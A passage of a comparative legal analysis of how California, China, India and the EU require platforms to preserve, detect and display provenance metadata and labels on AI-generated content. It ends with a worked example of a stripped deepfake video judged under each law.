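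A platform has a stronger defence against a claim that it knowingly stripped manifests if its detector failed to find them, as Pinterest's apparently did with Google's manifests in March 2026. If the same failure happened in 2027, Pinterest could still be in breach of the duty to detect them.

An earlier draft of AB 853 did not include the words "knowingly" or "technically feasible". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes this draft, which banned stripping outright and also covered web browsers, advertising networks and ordinary messaging apps. It also prohibited platforms from retaining personal provenance data, so a platform that received a signed picture containing the photographer's name would have had to keep the signature and discard the name.

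The evidence on feasibility mostly favours a strict reading for images, because Cloudflare and Fastly already re-sign resized pictures and keep the earlier manifests. TikTok already adds C2PA data to some video downloads, which suggests that signing video is feasible too, but its data replaces the original record. That probably still counts as stripping, even though the new file is correctly labelled as AI-made. TikTok could avoid this by including the old manifest as an ingredient.

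Re-encoding writes a new file, but if that meant it stripped nothing, this ban would have almost no effect. The law also refers to "content" rather than files, and a resized copy of a video is still the same content in the ordinary sense.

The duty to detect provenance data is harder for encrypted messaging services to meet. A service that lets users send files to more than 100 people at once can count as a mass messaging platform, but its servers can't check an encrypted video for a manifest. The app on the sender's phone could check before encrypting the file. Such services may have to build this check into their apps, because the duty has no exception for cases where detection isn't technically feasible.

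### Three ways to let users inspect the data

Under AB 2713, a platform can let users inspect provenance data by displaying it, linking to a website or app that displays it, or letting users download it. Displaying it in the app is easiest for viewers, but they have to trust the platform's summary. A link to an outside checking tool lets them check the data independently, if the tool can obtain the original manifest.

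The download option in AB 853 caused the most trouble. It let platforms meet the duty by offering the content with its provenance data attached, and copyright owners worried that this would encourage piracy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Under AB 2713, the platform offers only the data, in a form that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. A written report would satisfy this requirement, but a raw C2PA manifest might not, because anyone can copy it into another file, even though its hard binding would then fail.

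None of the three options requires the data to be in the copy that viewers see. A platform that kept manifests on its own servers, roughly as Young and colleagues suggest, could therefore satisfy the inspection rule. It would still have to comply with the separate ban on stripping, which covers the distributed copy and any download.

### Platform duties in China and India

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. Generators must put a mark in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms must check uploads for that mark and label the post according to what they find:

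| What the platform finds | What its label must convey |
|---|---|
| A mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The platform suspects AI generation |

In each case the platform must write its own information, including its name or code, into the file's metadata. This suits re-encoding better than California's approach, since the platform can add a new mark to the new file without preserving the original one. However, the evidence is weaker because the metadata need not be signed. The measures also prohibit people from "maliciously" deleting or altering marks, which probably excludes routine compression.

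India amended its Information Technology rules in February 2026. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and prominently label posts that turn out to be synthetic. A platform that fails can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

The Indian rules also require services that offer generation tools to add permanent metadata, as far as technically feasible, and forbid them from enabling its removal. It is less clear how far that ban applies to a platform that only distributes videos, because the duties specific to large social platforms concern declarations, verification and labels. Those duties don't depend on metadata, so they can apply to a video from a generator that adds no mark, although the platform then needs a working detection model.

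### Objections to preservation rules

CCIA's objection to the cost of preserving training opt-outs applies equally to AI marks. It has some merit in California, where the stripping ban mentions only technical feasibility, so a platform that could re-sign its copies would have to do so, however expensive that was. Article 50(2) takes into account implementation cost as well as technical feasibility.

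The ban, however, applies only to large services and only to files that arrive with standard-compliant data. Services could also reduce the cost of complying by storing manifests outside the file, if a court accepts that replacing an embedded manifest with a link does not count as stripping it.

Paying the penalty may cost a platform less than complying. California can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If stripping metadata counts as one violation a day, a platform would owe about $1.8 million for a full year. If each stripped file also counts, 1,000 files would cost $5 million. The statute doesn't settle which reading is right. Only public authorities can sue, so a viewer deceived by an unlabelled video has no claim under the act.

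California's wording is also vague. The law doesn't list the "widely adopted" specifications or the "established" standards bodies, so a platform has to guess whether, for example, a new watermark format qualifies. In SB 1000's findings, the legislature says that provenance technology is still developing and the law has to be adaptable. Naming C2PA would have made compliance simpler but could have tied the law to a standard with known security weaknesses. An official list that regulators could update would address both concerns.

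TechNet, a technology trade group, supported SB 1000 on condition of further changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes TechNet's complaint that AI developers would have to police businesses that license their systems. The final law addresses part of this complaint, since developers don't have to monitor licensees and must act only when they know of a violation.

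Companies can fairly complain that they had too little time to prepare for the detailed rules, but not for the main duties. California finalised its platform rules on 30 September 2026, three months before they apply, but platforms had known since October 2025 that a ban on stripping provenance data was coming. AI companies in the EU had less notice of the exact requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* came out on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before Article 50 took effect, though existing systems had until December to comply.

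Platforms have good reason to remove some metadata, such as names and locations, but AI labels can raise privacy concerns too. Disability Rights California noted that some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. A mark on their recordings could reveal a disability and label their own words as synthetic. SB 1000's author feared that a complete exemption would create a loophole, so the final law exempts assistive systems only until 2029. After that, the hidden disclosure must state whether the system is mainly an assistive technology. That statement prevents the speech from looking fake but makes the disability easier to infer, and platforms may have to preserve it. The exemption for personal information might help, but only if a regulator accepts that the mark reveals something about the speaker.

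A rule that requires platforms to preserve AI marks also preserves false ones. The Assembly committee warns that someone can pass a real photograph through an AI system to give it a false AI watermark. Platforms that keep and display such marks could help discredit genuine evidence. SB 1000 reduces this risk by requiring a record of whether the system created or altered the content, so viewers could at least see that an original existed. Deleting all marks would remove the false ones, but also the accurate ones, which are much more numerous.

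### One stripped video under four laws

Suppose a private individual uses an AI service in January 2027 to make a realistic video of a real mayor ordering an evacuation. The service adds a signed manifest and an invisible watermark, but no visible label. The person posts the video on a large social platform without mentioning AI. The platform re-encodes the video, drops the manifest even though it could have kept it, and shows no label.

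| Law | AI service | Person who posts the video | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Complies with the marking duty | Not covered, because the use is personal | No breach of Article 50; a breach of the Digital Services Act only if its overall response to risk is inadequate |
| California | Probably complies | No duty | In breach for showing nothing, and probably for stripping |
| China | In breach for omitting the visible label, unless the user asked for an unlabelled copy and accepted responsibility | In breach for not declaring AI use | In breach if the metadata carried the required mark |
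| India | In breach for omitting the visible label | Must answer truthfully when the platform asks | In breach if it did not ask, or did not properly check the answer |

In the EU, the video can reach millions of people unlabelled without anyone breaking Article 50. If a political party had made it, the party would be a deployer and would have to disclose the deepfake, but the platform could still delete the manifest.

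A platform that labels a video but drops its manifest satisfies India's labelling duty. It also complies in China if it writes its own mark into the new file. In California it meets the display rule but probably still breaches the ban on stripping provenance data. The difference matters when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, because the label stays on the first platform.

If the manifest was lost before the upload, for instance because the person saved the video with a right-click, the platform has no manifest to strip. California's law might still require it to use the watermark to find a stored manifest, because that manifest is "associated with" the video, but only if the watermark and stored manifest together meet a recognised standard. In China and India, the platform would have to rely on the uploader's honesty or on its own detection. The EU's Article 50 would again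 require nothing of the platform.
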